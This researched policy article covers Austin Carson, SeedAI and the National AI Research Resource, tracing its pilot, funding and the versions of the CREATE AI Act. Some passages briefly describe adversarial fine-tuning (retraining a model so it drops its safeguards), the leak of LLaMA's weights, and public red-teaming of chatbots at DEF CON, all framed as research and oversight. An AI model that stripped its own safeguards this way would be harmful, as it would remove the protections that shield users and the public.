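# Austin Carson's case for a National AI Research Resource and public access to computing power

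## What is the National AI Research Resource, and who is Austin Carson?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States programme that shares computing power, data, AI models, software and training with researchers, teachers and students. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, leads it together with companies, nonprofits and other agencies. It started as a pilot in January 2024, and in September 2026 NSF announced a centre to run it for the longer term. Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who later ran Nvidia's Washington office, has campaigned for the resource through SeedAI, the nonprofit he founded in 2021. The idea is older than SeedAI, and its best-known early supporters were at Stanford University.

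### Compute, and why universities run short of it

In AI, "compute" means the processing power needed to train, run and test a model. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many small calculations at once. During training, a system works through many examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Using the finished model is called "inference". In a spring 2022 episode of the podcast Tech'ed Up, *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, Carson explained both terms using the example of a child learning to cross the street. Training is like the child's attempts, including the ones where a parent grabs the child, which all contribute to a mental model of crossing. Inference is like the adult later using that model to cross without thinking about it.

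A university group may go without computing power because it is too expensive. *National AI Research Resource* (2020), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), put the cost of computing for Google's chatbot Meena at nearly $1.5 million, and the largest models now cost many times more. A grant does not always solve the problem, because the chips are scarce. Sourwine, reporting for the Center for Digital Education, found that the shortage of GPUs limits both computer scientists and researchers from other fields who are only starting to use AI. Access to data is the other bottleneck, since companies and government agencies hold most of the large collections.

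Counts of new models give some idea of the imbalance. Stanford HAI's *We Must Pass the Create AI Act* (2023), citing HAI's annual AI Index, gave 32 AI breakthroughs from industry in 2022, three from universities and none from government. Klosowski's *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026) cited the Index's 2026 edition, in which companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. These numbers show who builds large models, but not how much of the gap comes from compute, because companies also have the data and pay higher salaries. The NAIRR Task Force, the federal committee that designed the resource, argued in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) that the causes reinforce one another, because unequal access helps drive top researchers out of universities and into a few rich corporations.

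### What a user gets

The law defines the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students in any scientific field access to computing, with AI-ready datasets stored alongside the machines, plus teaching tools and user support. In practice, users apply for resources listed in a catalogue, and slides from the NAIRR Pilot (2025) describe the main ways to do so. A full-scale request requires a three-page proposal. A start-up request requires only a short project description and leads to an award within two weeks, though the programme caps the amount. Teachers apply separately for resources to use in class.

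A University of Michigan group received one of the early awards to look for better energy storage materials, which matter for electric transport. According to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the group used the pilot to access Nvidia's DGX Cloud (time on Nvidia machines over the internet), Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenAI's services. It then combined a model that predicts the properties of molecules with large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to speed up the search. The work was still in progress, and NSF named no new material. The award seems fairly typical in bundling services from several suppliers that the group would otherwise have had to buy separately.

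Other users get time on publicly funded supercomputers. NCSA (2024), the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, reported that doctoral students at the University of Utah were using its DeltaAI machine to test how accurate, reliable and trustworthy language models are when compressed to run on less hardware.

The NAIRR Pilot depends on gifts, so the resources it can offer change. Its slides from 2026 listed Nvidia's DGX Cloud, one of the services the Michigan group had used, as on pause, along with Amazon's and Google's clouds.

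### From a Stanford proposal to a federal programme

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, then the co-directors of Stanford HAI, proposed a "National Research Cloud" in October 2019. Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* (2019) called for at least $120 billion of federal spending over ten years on research, education and new companies, and mentioned the cloud in a single sentence on public research. Li and Etchemendy argued that training AI takes so much data and computing power that giant corporations have the advantage, and that these corporations have incentives to pursue clicks over benefits to society.

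By March 2020, Li and Etchemendy were asking only for the cloud, and they wanted a government-led task force to plan it. The leaders of 22 universities had signed a joint letter in support, but Stanford HAI held it back when the pandemic struck. Etchemendy also made a regional argument, saying in Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) that researchers at a college "in a state like Kansas" had no way to do this kind of work. Carson would later make a similar point about the geography of AI, but Etchemendy made it about a year and a half before SeedAI opened. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* counts Li and Etchemendy among the first to call for such a resource.

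Congress took up the request in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which told NSF and the White House science office to set up the Task Force. It began work in June 2021 with twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Its members included Li; Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud; and the heads of academic computing efforts in Texas and California. They held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts before delivering a full plan in January 2023.

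The plan describes a federated infrastructure, in which computing sites and data collections stay separate but users reach them all through one shared system. One federal agency would house the programme, and a committee from several agencies would set its direction. An independent "Operating Entity" would run the portal and handle daily requests. Universities, laboratories and companies would compete for federal money to supply computing, data and testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out and measuring AI systems. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the service open to US universities, nonprofits, start-ups and small businesses.

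The Task Force split the system into an open zone for ordinary science and a secure zone, with stricter controls, for legally protected data such as health records. It also asked for both "capacity", meaning room for a large number of users, and "capability", meaning enough power in one place to train a demanding model. On a fixed budget, more of one leaves less of the other, because hundreds of smaller projects can't use the chips that one team ties up for a month of training. The Task Force dealt with this mostly by asking for more money. It proposed $2.6 billion over six years, with new equipment every two years to keep the hardware up to date.

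The Task Force had also sketched a pilot that could start while Congress considered the full version, and the pilot came first. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NSF 90 days to launch it, and NSF (2024) did so in January 2024. UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that collaborate, described it as a two-year programme with 10 other federal agencies and more than 25 outside partners. By its account, NSF had put in $30 million, and private industry was adding $80 million a year in goods and services rather than cash. NSF's list of partners includes $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft, up to $1 million of OpenAI credits for research on AI safety and the effects of AI on society, and access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers on climate projects. The largest contribution with a published value is Nvidia's, at $30 million.

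The pilot was due to end in January 2026. It continued under a new president, and NSF is now making it permanent, as Kelley (2026) reported that September in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A new NSF operations centre will coordinate the suppliers and run the portal, much as the Task Force's Operating Entity would have done. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner, on an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted between $55 million and $65 million a year for its version of the same job, so the actual NAIRR is much smaller than the planned one, at least in its central operations. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced as a bill in July 2023, would give the resource a basis in law.

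### Carson, Nvidia and the Florida project

Carson studied journalism and began in communications on Capitol Hill, where a boss gave him technology policy because, he says, he would not stop talking about it. He rose to legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, and helped found an association for congressional staff who work on technology. On 31 January 2017 TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, announced him as its first executive director. The think tank's announcement, TechFreedom (2017), and Carson himself both use that name, though two biographies, Stanford HAI's *Austin Carson* and NVIDIA's *Austin Carson*, call it the "Technology Freedom Institute". He then spent three and a half years at Nvidia, where he set up and led the government affairs office in Washington. He launched SeedAI in October 2021, according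 to TheBridge, a networking site for people in technology and politics.

Carson traces SeedAI to one project from his years at Nvidia. In July 2020 the University of Florida announced a partnership with the company. The university's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA* (2020) gives the terms. Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of Nvidia and a Florida graduate, gave $25 million. Nvidia gave another $25 million in hardware, software, training and services, and the university added $20 million. The money paid for a supercomputer with 1,120 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then its newest. Delta, one of the federally supported machines in the NAIRR pilot, has 400. The university also promised to hire 100 more AI faculty, teach AI across all disciplines, and work with schools and community colleges.

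"I really loved it," Carson said of the project on the podcast in 2022, and listed its parts: a computer powerful enough for advanced research; a large body of health-care data, with the legal protections and agreements that let people use it; the university's investment in researchers and teachers; and partnerships that would bring the new courses to nearby institutions, especially those that serve minority students. The university's announcement includes nearly all of this, but presents health care as one of many applications. Treating data as equal in importance to the computer is Carson's own interpretation, though it matches the way the NAIRR combines datasets with computers.

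In *Building AI Across America*, an online talk that October, Carson (2022) said the project had pushed aside misconceptions about where AI development is bound to happen and where it isn't. He wanted to turn Florida into a template, backed by public and private money, whose parts other communities could adapt to their own strengths. He thought a company was the wrong place to do this from because the work needed a broad and balanced coalition. The name SeedAI comes from the idea that the right components, planted together in a place, grow into a local AI ecosystem.

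Florida is a shaky model in one respect, because few universities have a graduate who co-founded Nvidia. Carson joked on the podcast about the people who came afterwards asking for a "gigantic free computer" and had to be told no. The template does not specify who pays for the most expensive ingredient. A public resource such as the NAIRR is one possible answer, and it was already moving through government when SeedAI launched, four months after the Task Force began work. SeedAI's kickoff event presented the NAIRR as one of the main openings for communities that wanted to build AI. In his *Written Comments* to a US Senate forum in 2023, Carson wrote that SeedAI had "long espoused the approach" and had hosted a launch event for the Task Force's final report. He also listed research and expert meetings on a national AI infrastructure that SeedAI had carried out with the Task Force and the Congressional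 AI Caucus. Carson was claiming that SeedAI had worked on the effort as well as supported it, but he did not claim the idea.

Nvidia sells the chips that such a resource uses. Carson estimated in the October 2022 talk that its products powered 80 to 90 per cent of all AI training, and Delta and other federally supported machines in the pilot run on them. Any large public purchase of compute would therefore probably send money to Nvidia, his former employer. Carson had left the company before he took up the campaign, and Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make the argument for public compute wrong. But it does make Nvidia's support, including its $30 million contribution, weak evidence that the policy is good.

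SeedAI's known funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose interest here is the risks of advanced AI, and Good Ventures, a foundation that gives on Open Philanthropy's advice. Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) records a grant of $1,610,178 in March 2025, which supports, among other things, SeedAI's policy work on how to test and evaluate AI systems. Good Ventures lists another grant of $1.5 million for senior staff, events and a "policy shop" to answer requests from policymakers.

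## What does Carson ask for, and why?

Carson made his case most fully in his 2023 comments to the Senate forum, where he recommended that policymakers bring AI tools and training directly to communities, build a federated national infrastructure along the lines of the NAIRR, and create cheap, open platforms where beginners could try AI. His October 2022 talk is less structured, and much of it is advice on dealing with congressional staff, but he also sketched a design for the infrastructure that he left out of the comments.

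### From a shortage of means to a say in AI

Carson wrote that AI talent is concentrated in a handful of companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, and that many able researchers and entrepreneurs lack the basic infrastructure to develop and test their ideas. A shared national resource would supply that infrastructure. More people could then build AI, some of them to solve problems in their own towns, and more places would get the jobs and income. People who had worked with the technology could also influence how companies deploy it and how governments regulate it. Without a deliberate effort, Carson expects AI to concentrate wealth and opportunity among a few, as he thinks earlier technologies did.

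Carson's comments give no figures for the concentration, but the NAIRR Task Force, whose report he cites, gathered some. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new companies fell. Of the AI doctorates that US residents earned in 2020, 7 per cent went to Hispanic students and 2 per cent to Black students. Like the counts of new models, these figures don't isolate the effect of compute, because too few doctoral places, or investors who only fund people they know, could produce similar numbers. Carson also described the Task Force's report as unanimous in calling for the resource. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reports only that "a majority" of members voted to approve it, which neither confirms nor rules out a unanimous vote.

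The geographical part of the claim is harder to establish. Carson and Michael McCaul, his old boss in Congress, wrote an op-ed for the Houston news site InnovationMap before a forum in the city. They warned that if the barrier to entry in AI keeps rising, the country will waste the ingenuity of people outside the field, which it needs because China has more people and can spend faster. But as a reason to hold the forum in Houston, they also cited a study in which the city gained 10.6 per cent new tech workers between 2020 and 2021 while the traditional hubs lost talent. This suggests that tech workers were already spreading out without a national resource, although most tech workers don't do AI research.

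One good example of talent in an unexpected place comes from SeedAI's own staff. In *Testimony of Denzel Wilson*, Wilson (2024) told a Senate subcommittee how he lost an oil and gas job during the pandemic, enrolled in the AI programme at Houston Community College, became the first graduate of its applied AI degree and won a national competition run by Intel. SeedAI hired him in 2023, and he became its grassroots programme manager. Wilson says a college course, a scholarship and a student club helped him, and he doesn't mention large-scale computing. His story is better evidence for Carson's belief that ability is widespread than for the belief that compute is what's missing.

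Carson drew on his own experience to support the last step in his argument, from building AI to influencing it. In the 2022 talk, he said he had failed to consider perhaps 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the things that worried people about AI, or their specific reasons for worrying. That range is only an impression, but it's a plausible reason to expect that a wider group of testers will find problems that a narrow one misses. It is less clear that anybody with power over AI will act on what the testers find.

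### A centre and many testbeds

Carson's design grew out of a problem with testing. In the talk he described a panel held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, while it was writing guidance on AI risk. The panellists agreed that context matters most, because a system's danger depends on where and how people use it. When they reached large language models, one panellist said they would never agree to validate one. Another thought a model would be obsolete before anyone finished validating it. The panel then moved on, which alarmed Carson because companies were already selling these models.

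Carson proposed a "test bed and working environment" where researchers could study a language model in a realistic setting. Companies, standards experts, government bodies and nonprofits would take part, and community colleges would get to work with the top research universities. Building commercial applications requires much of the same computing and data, and many of the same people, so a test bed could also serve local businesses. Carson liked this mixture partly because it kept the project from leaning too far towards either safety or commerce.

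Carson then described how the NAIRR would work with the testbeds. The transcript is garbled here, but he seems to have meant that the country needs a central resource, and that testbeds in many regions, connected to it, could supply most of the compute. Money for the testbeds would come through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking and set out new science programmes. Supporters of the NAIRR would then not have to fight for billions of dollars for one enormous purchase. Carson compared such a purchase to JEDI, the Pentagon's plan to buy cloud computing from a single supplier, which it abandoned in 2021 after a long legal battle between the bidders. A network would also give each region a stake. Carson imagined telling people, "We're gonna be able to put one of these things in Alabama." He thought the resource would fail in its purpose unless everybody had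 a substantial tie to it, though he said that people he respected disagreed.

The plan is politically clever because a testbed in a congressional district gives that district's office a link to constituents. Earlier in the talk, Carson had advised his audience never to underestimate such a link, and to find out what a congressional office wants for its boss and its district. He insisted that he wasn't being sly and that he also thought the plan was the right design.

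But spreading machines across many sites has a technical drawback that Carson didn't discuss. Chips that train one large model together have to exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Ten sites with 100 GPUs each can serve many small projects, but they are not a substitute for one site with 1,000 when training a large model. In the Task Force's terms, his network would be strong on capacity but weak on capability unless the centre were quite large.

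The Task Force gave testbeds a much smaller role. Researchers would use them to compare methods or check whether a system was ready for the next stage of development. Testbeds would be one item in the NAIRR's catalogue, and most of the computing would come from other suppliers. The Task Force also ruled out using them to validate commercial products, while Carson wanted research and commercialization to share a site. When he endorsed the Task Force's plan a year later, he did not repeat the idea that testbeds should supply most of the compute.

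In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a programme close to Carson's earlier proposal for a centre with regional sites. NSF traces the programme to a White House report and doesn't mention Carson. Each hub is a consortium of universities, state and local governments, companies and donors that pool their resources to build and run computers for researchers and students in the region. NSF encourages the hubs to connect to the NAIRR so that they can borrow capacity when their own runs short, and says the new NAIRR operations centre will coordinate with them. The funding differs from Carson's proposal, because NSF pays for coordination, specialist staff and training but leaves the partners to find the compute. Regions without a rich university or a generous company, the ones Carson most wanted to reach, may therefore struggle to form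 a hub.

### A place to study risky models

In the Senate comments, Carson also suggested uses for the NAIRR in AI safety. It could support structured access, in which approved researchers study a model under set conditions without its developer releasing it publicly. It might also host confidential exchanges of information between government agencies, research institutions and AI companies.

Carson also saw a use for the resource in auditing. He expected independent auditors to do much of the critical work of understanding advanced AI, and he wanted their findings collected in one place, along with company disclosures and the results of government investigations, in a form that people could use. He proposed a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0", with a broader range of community members, to help direct how research and regulation inform each other. He wanted the rules to be practical and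 based on tested facts.

One of Carson's suggestions concerns model weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run and modify it. If the risks of publishing weights outweighed the benefits, Carson wrote, the NAIRR could serve as a "semi-public environment" for research on safety and on adversarial fine-tuning, which means retraining a model so that it drops its safeguards or behaves harmfully. Outsiders could then study these dangers before anyone exploited them.

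Carson put all this in terms of what the NAIRR "can" or "might" do. He gave no worked example, and he didn't explain who would approve the researchers or why a company would hand over a sensitive model. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that earlier that year Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, and a week later the weights had leaked. The leak supports Carson's view that risky models need a controlled setting, but it also shows that vetting people isn't enough if each of them receives a copy. The weights would have to stay on the facility's own machines, with researchers working on them there.

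The Task Force's secure zone may not suit this work, because it was planned for protected data and a powerful model is a different kind of target. A federated system could also give a thief more sites to try. Seger and colleagues note that limiting compute is one way to stop malicious people from building or modifying large models, so anyone who gives out large amounts of it should weigh the risks first. Carson's comments don't address this problem.

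### $2.6 billion, paid upfront

Carson asked for the full sum in the Task Force's plan, $2.6 billion over six years, and thought it was probably too low given how fast generative AI was developing. The Task Force had wanted $2.25 billion of this spent on the resources themselves, in rounds of $750 million every two years. Congress would appropriate that money to several agencies. Most of the rest would pay for the Operating Entity.

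Carson departed from the plan on funding. Congress normally authorizes a programme in one law and then decides in separate appropriations how much money it gets, which may be less than the authorized amount or nothing. Carson wanted Congress to provide the whole sum at the start, outside the normal process, as it had for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. That act illustrates why he cared about the difference. According to the Task Force, it appropriated money for advanced computing hardware but only authorized the investments meant to bring a wider range of Americans into science and engineering. Carson's 2022 testbed plan had probably depended in part on funding that was only authorized.

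Upfront funding makes sense for machines that take years to plan and buy. But it also means Congress loses its yearly chance to check whether the programme works, a loss that matters more when nobody has run one at this scale before.

To justify the price, Carson claimed, without offering a calculation, that a fully working NAIRR would probably match the economic and security benefits of the CHIPS Act, dollar for dollar. The act was little more than a year old and its benefits were still mostly forecasts, so the comparison is best read as advocacy. The precedent for his proposed funding method is much firmer than his estimate of the benefits.

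SeedAI has not always stated the number correctly. Wilson gave the correct figure in the body of his 2024 testimony but, almost certainly by mistake, ended by asking for "$2.6 billion a year for six years", which would total $15.6 billion.

Carson also urged agencies, companies and philanthropists to fund "grand challenges" that would start on the NAIRR's research before Congress acted. He said SeedAI was in early discussions about an innovation lab to demonstrate a small federated system.

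### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

Carson describes SeedAI's purpose as democratizing access to AI and to jobs, and making sure that communities have a voice in how companies develop and deploy it. These are different aims, and people often run them together. Seger and colleagues separate four things that "democratizing AI" can mean:

- **Use:** more people can use AI tools.
- **Development:** more people can help design and build AI.
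- **Profits:** the money that AI companies make reaches more people. Carson's concern is with benefits more broadly, including jobs and local growth.
- **Governance:** more people influence the decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

Expanding access to compute is a way of democratizing AI development. Seger and colleagues argue that democratizing governance takes precedence over other kinds of democratization, because a public that had a real say might choose to restrict access to some systems. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) still separates the two, treating collaborative model-building as democratizing development and distinguishing it from efforts to make AI reflect the public's preferences. For Carson's case, this means that a successful NAIRR could enable far more people to build AI without changing who makes the important decisions.

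SeedAI's longest-running project, AI Across America, mostly serves development and local benefits. SeedAI launched it with the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of House members interested in AI, to help bring AI education, training and research to communities across the country. At the launch Carson cited a Morning Consult survey, commissioned by SeedAI, in which Americans across the political spectrum supported federal investment in this work. He gave no percentages, and a poll can't show whether a popular idea works. TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics* dates the kickoff in the San Francisco Bay Area to 2 June 2022. Forums in Chicago, Houston and Washington followed. Some of the results Carson hoped for were modest and practical. In the 2022 talk he described finding that Shell was working on predictive maintenance, the use of data to foresee when equipment will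 fail, while students at a community college were doing the same work, and he wanted to pair them up.

The project has since moved further towards governance. SeedAI's *AI Across America* agenda for its meeting in Birmingham, Alabama, on 14 October 2026 lists a session on how the state should govern AI, with two state legislators and Alabama's chief AI officer. Carson was scheduled to moderate a discussion of AI in scientific research. Another session covered who gets access to Alabama's computing infrastructure and what communities receive in return for hosting data centres. Four years earlier, Carson had used Alabama as his example of a place that should have a testbed. The speakers listed for the infrastructure session came from two universities' computing departments, the power company, a chamber of commerce and an economic development body. They can get infrastructure built, but residents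 who object to a data centre would need another way to be heard.

The work with community colleges is aimed at skills and jobs. Carson's 2023 comments list the creation of a national AI consortium, which included colleges in Houston, Miami and the Phoenix area, among SeedAI's programmes. A year later Wilson credited Miami Dade College with launching the National Applied AI Consortium, with the same partners, and described SeedAI as a supporter. SeedAI had also given just over $90,000 in small grants to nine colleges and universities, enough for student clubs and projects but not for much computing. Wilson called such partnerships the "last-mile" part of the NAIRR because they help communities put its research to use.

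Public red-teaming comes closer to giving people influence. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, and anyone who can type can do it with a chatbot. SeedAI tried the format with Houston students in March 2023 and at Howard University that June, then helped organise a much larger event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August. By Wilson's count, 2,244 people tested models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. SeedAI and its partners brought 220 of them, students and entrepreneurs from Tulsa, community colleges and historically black institutions. Judging by these numbers, people will turn up and can do the work. But the companies supplied the models and decided what to fix, so the public could inform decisions but had no share in making them. Seger and colleagues discuss outside evaluation under development rather than governance.

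The same limit applies to the NAIRR as the Task Force designed it. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) borrows a test from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Under this test, a community governs a resource only if most of the people affected by its rules can take part in changing them. The Task Force planned a committee of users from research, communities and business, but Nextgov describes its role as advising the organisation that runs the NAIRR. Carson's broader advisory committee would bring in more people, but he didn't propose giving it a vote.

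SeedAI returned to compute at a two-day workshop in Washington in January 2026, attended by about 100 people from government, universities, business and nonprofits. Carson was one of five organisers, but the findings in SeedAI's *AI-Ready America* reflect the participants' views and not necessarily his. The participants recommended a larger federal effort to share compute and new regional "compute commons" at public universities, community colleges and small business centres. Federal seed money would attract matching funds from states and localities, and poorly resourced regions would have priority. The proposal is recognisably the 2022 design with training and technical help added. NSF, which leads the NAIRR, helped pay for the workshop and sent several of its officials, so the recommendations aren't an independent endorsement of the programme.

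Most of the workshop was about other things. The participants concluded that the country's adoption of AI is limited mainly by the capacity of people others rely on for guidance, such as teachers, nurses and small business advisers, who need training and paid time to learn. NSF's AI-Ready America initiative, which lists the workshop report among NSF's resources, has a similar emphasis, with $1 million a year for each state hub to coordinate training and practical help. This weakens the broader hope that shared infrastructure will by itself bring AI's benefits to places that have missed out, though it doesn't contradict Carson's case for researchers, who do need compute. The participants also asked NSF to fund a study of where in the country compute and data fall short and by how much, a measurement that Carson's argument has always needed.

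## What would the CREATE AI Act do, and how has Carson supported it?

Congress has ordered a plan for the NAIRR but has never required anyone to build it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the pilot, and although NSF kept the programme going, a future director could drop it. The CREATE AI Act, short for Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence, would make running the resource a legal duty.

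The three main versions of the CREATE AI Act are a 2023 House bill (H.R. 5077), a 2025 House bill (H.R. 2385) and a 2026 Senate bill (S. 4441). In June 2026, a House committee replaced the whole text of the 2025 bill with a substitute. The substitute and the Senate bill are much shorter than the earlier texts and leave more to NSF.

### The 2023 design

The U.S. House's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* follows the Task Force's plan closely. It would give NSF one year to establish the resource. The director of the White House science office would chair a steering subcommittee of federal agencies, which would approve the operating plan, define performance measures and check results against them every year. An office inside NSF, with at least three full-time staff, would oversee daily work. It would also choose a nongovernmental Operating Entity by competition and could replace it for poor performance.

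The bill would put companies, academics and public interest groups on advisory committees and exempt those committees from the federal law that normally opens such meetings to the public. This is a weak part of the design for someone like Carson, who wants communities to have a say in AI.

The resource would have to offer computing, data, educational tools and testbeds, as far as appropriations allowed. The computing would include commercial cloud services and an interface for structured access to AI models. That interface is close to, but not the same as, Carson's idea of a controlled place to study risky models. An interface usually lets researchers send questions to a model, but the adversarial fine-tuning he had in mind changes the model itself.

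The bill also reserved "a significant percentage" of each year's computing for projects mainly about safety, security, privacy, ethics, civil rights or similar topics. It did not define "significant." When demand exceeded supply, NSF's office would have to consider those projects first. Because chips are so scarce, demand would probably exceed supply most of the time.

### What the later versions changed

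Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill has the same basic structure, but they cut the words "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" from its first aim. They also cut the references to groups historically underrepresented in science and most of the references to civil rights. They kept the priority for safety research and a finding, close to Carson's own argument, that poor access to computing and data had left the AI research community insufficiently diverse.

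The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) has only two aims, which are to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to develop AI skills in the workforce. It has no steering subcommittee. An office within NSF's existing computing infrastructure division would run the programme and hand tasks to outside organisations as needed. NSF would still have to provide models and testbeds, but the bill drops the requirement for structured access and the priority for safety research. *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, still lists "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" AI among the bill's aims, but that phrase comes from the 2023 version, and the new text doesn't mention safety.

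The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) adds a condition to the bill, requiring NSF to establish the NAIRR only if its director determines that the pilot "is successful". The substitute doesn't define success or set a deadline for deciding, and NSF would be judging its own programme. It also drops the independent assessment in the earlier House bills, leaving the Operating Entity to publish annual reviews of the resource it runs. But it restores civil rights and civil liberties to the list of concerns that NSF must consider when it reviews resources.

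| | 2023 House bill | 2025 House bill | 2026 Senate bill | 2026 House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline to establish the NAIRR** | One year | One year | One year | None, and only if NSF finds the pilot successful |
| **Who directs it** | NSF with a steering subcommittee of agencies | NSF with a steering subcommittee of agencies | An office inside NSF | NSF's director, with an existing committee of agencies |
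| **Priority for safety and related research** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Outside contributions** | In kind | Cash, services and property | In kind | In kind |
| **Sum authorized** | None | None | None | None |

The rules on who may use the resource have changed less. In every version, researchers, teachers and students based in the United States qualify through a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre or a small business that has received federal money. The Senate bill adds Congress and the courts to this list. The 2023, 2025 and Senate bills exclude anyone who works for the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The substitute bars any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern", which includes China. Read literally, this could exclude an American university that has a campus in such a country.

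NSF may charge for access, at rates that differ by type of user, but must offer a free tier. In the House texts, the size of the free tier depends on appropriated funds, expected costs and demand, so a poorly funded NAIRR could meet the requirement with very little free computing. The Senate bill refers to "available funds", which could include money from other sources. The bill would also let NSF keep the fees it collects and spend them on the programme without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money.

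### Donations instead of a budget

The biggest change in 2025 was a new one-sentence section on funding, which would authorize the NAIRR to accept, to the maximum extent practicable, "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector". CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) quotes the sponsors as saying this would achieve the programme's impact "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure". They expected partners to contribute cloud computing, storage, datasets, AI models and teaching tools.

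The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, supports the NAIRR but worried that Congress might order NSF to run it without appropriating any money for it. CRA warned that NSF, which was facing possible cuts to its budget and staff, would then have to take the money from its other work, and that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap. It asked whether maintaining the programme without federal support would be prudent.

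CRA also objected that the bill authorized no specific sum, which it attributed to the budget climate of 2025. But the 2023 House bill had no figure either, so what was new was the donation clause. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, went further and reported that donations would fund the NAIRR "instead of new federal appropriations". The bill permits donations, and Congress could still appropriate money. The danger CRA described arises because the bill requires the resource to be established but doesn't guarantee money for it.

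Both 2026 texts leave out the cash clause, but neither replaces it with federal money. The substitute directs NSF to seek partners who will make in-kind contributions. This may make the programme more dependent on its donors' choices, because NSF could spend a cash gift on whatever researchers lack, while cloud credits work only on the donor's cloud. Donors can also stop giving, and several commercial cloud services in the pilot have already gone on pause.

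This falls well short of the $2.6 billion, paid upfront, that Carson requested in 2023. He might still value the CREATE AI Act, because a programme with its own statute is harder to cancel and gives supporters something specific to ask appropriators to fund. The Act would provide the legal authorisation he asked for, but later Congresses would have to decide on the funding.

### SeedAI's endorsements and Carson's 2026 statement

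SeedAI has publicly supported the bill since at least 15 November 2023, when it was one of 13 signatories to a letter asking House members to cosponsor H.R. 5077. Chamber of Progress (2023), a technology industry group, published the letter. SeedAI signed again on 26 September 2024, when a coalition of 14 organisations led by TechNet, a network of technology executives, urged House leaders to pass the bill, either on its own or as part of must-pass legislation. CRA also signed, about six months before it published its warning about donations.

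In the 2024 letter, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024), the coalition argued that the NAIRR would help smaller public universities and community colleges, spread innovation beyond Silicon Valley and strengthen the country against China. Carson has made similar points, but the wording is the coalition's, and most of its members were industry groups.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists SeedAI as an endorser of the current House bill, along with an engineers' association and a technology trade body. The committee's page for the 2023 bill, *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act*, lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among its endorsers but not SeedAI, even though SeedAI had signed both letters. Such lists are evidently incomplete, so a missing name doesn't mean that an organisation stayed neutral.

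One of the four House members who introduced the first bill was Michael McCaul, Carson's former boss and the co-author of his Houston op-ed. This connection may have made it easier for Carson to be heard, but it isn't evidence that he shaped the bill, whose contents mostly follow the Task Force's report. The letters and endorsements show SeedAI's support, but not that this support changed the text or won a vote.

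Carson supported the Senate bill in a press release from Senator Todd Young's office on 29 April 2026. He called access to compute, data and tools "major bottlenecks for AI" and said Congress could promote American competitiveness by removing them for "students, researchers, scientists, startups, and established businesses alike". He said putting the NAIRR into law would help do this and urged "swift passage", but he didn't mention funding.

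The eligibility rules cover only part of that list. Students and scientists qualify if they belong to an eligible institution. A start-up qualifies only if it is a small business that has already received federal funding, such as a small business research grant, and many start-ups have not. However, the Senate bill, like the other versions, waives the rule that counts a firm together with its affiliates, so a start-up with a large investor can still qualify as small.

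An established company too large to meet the official definition of a small business has no right to use the NAIRR, although NSF and the White House science office could decide to admit it. Big companies could also benefit indirectly, for example by hiring people trained on the resource or using research produced with it. Carson said only that the law would help, which could include these indirect benefits, but a business owner who read the statement might reasonably expect access that the bill doesn't give.

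Carson's 2026 statement also differs in emphasis from his 2023 comments to the Senate forum, which began with the concentration of AI talent in a few companies and the communities this leaves out. In 2026 he gave competitiveness as the reason, and the only trace of the regional argument is the phrase "across the country". In the same release, Senator Cory Booker, not Carson, warned against letting a few large companies shape AI research. But Carson and McCaul had already made competition with China part of their case in Houston. The 2026 statement is a single four-sentence press quotation, written for a release in which Senator Young opened with China, so it can't show that Carson changed his mind.

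### Three years in Congress

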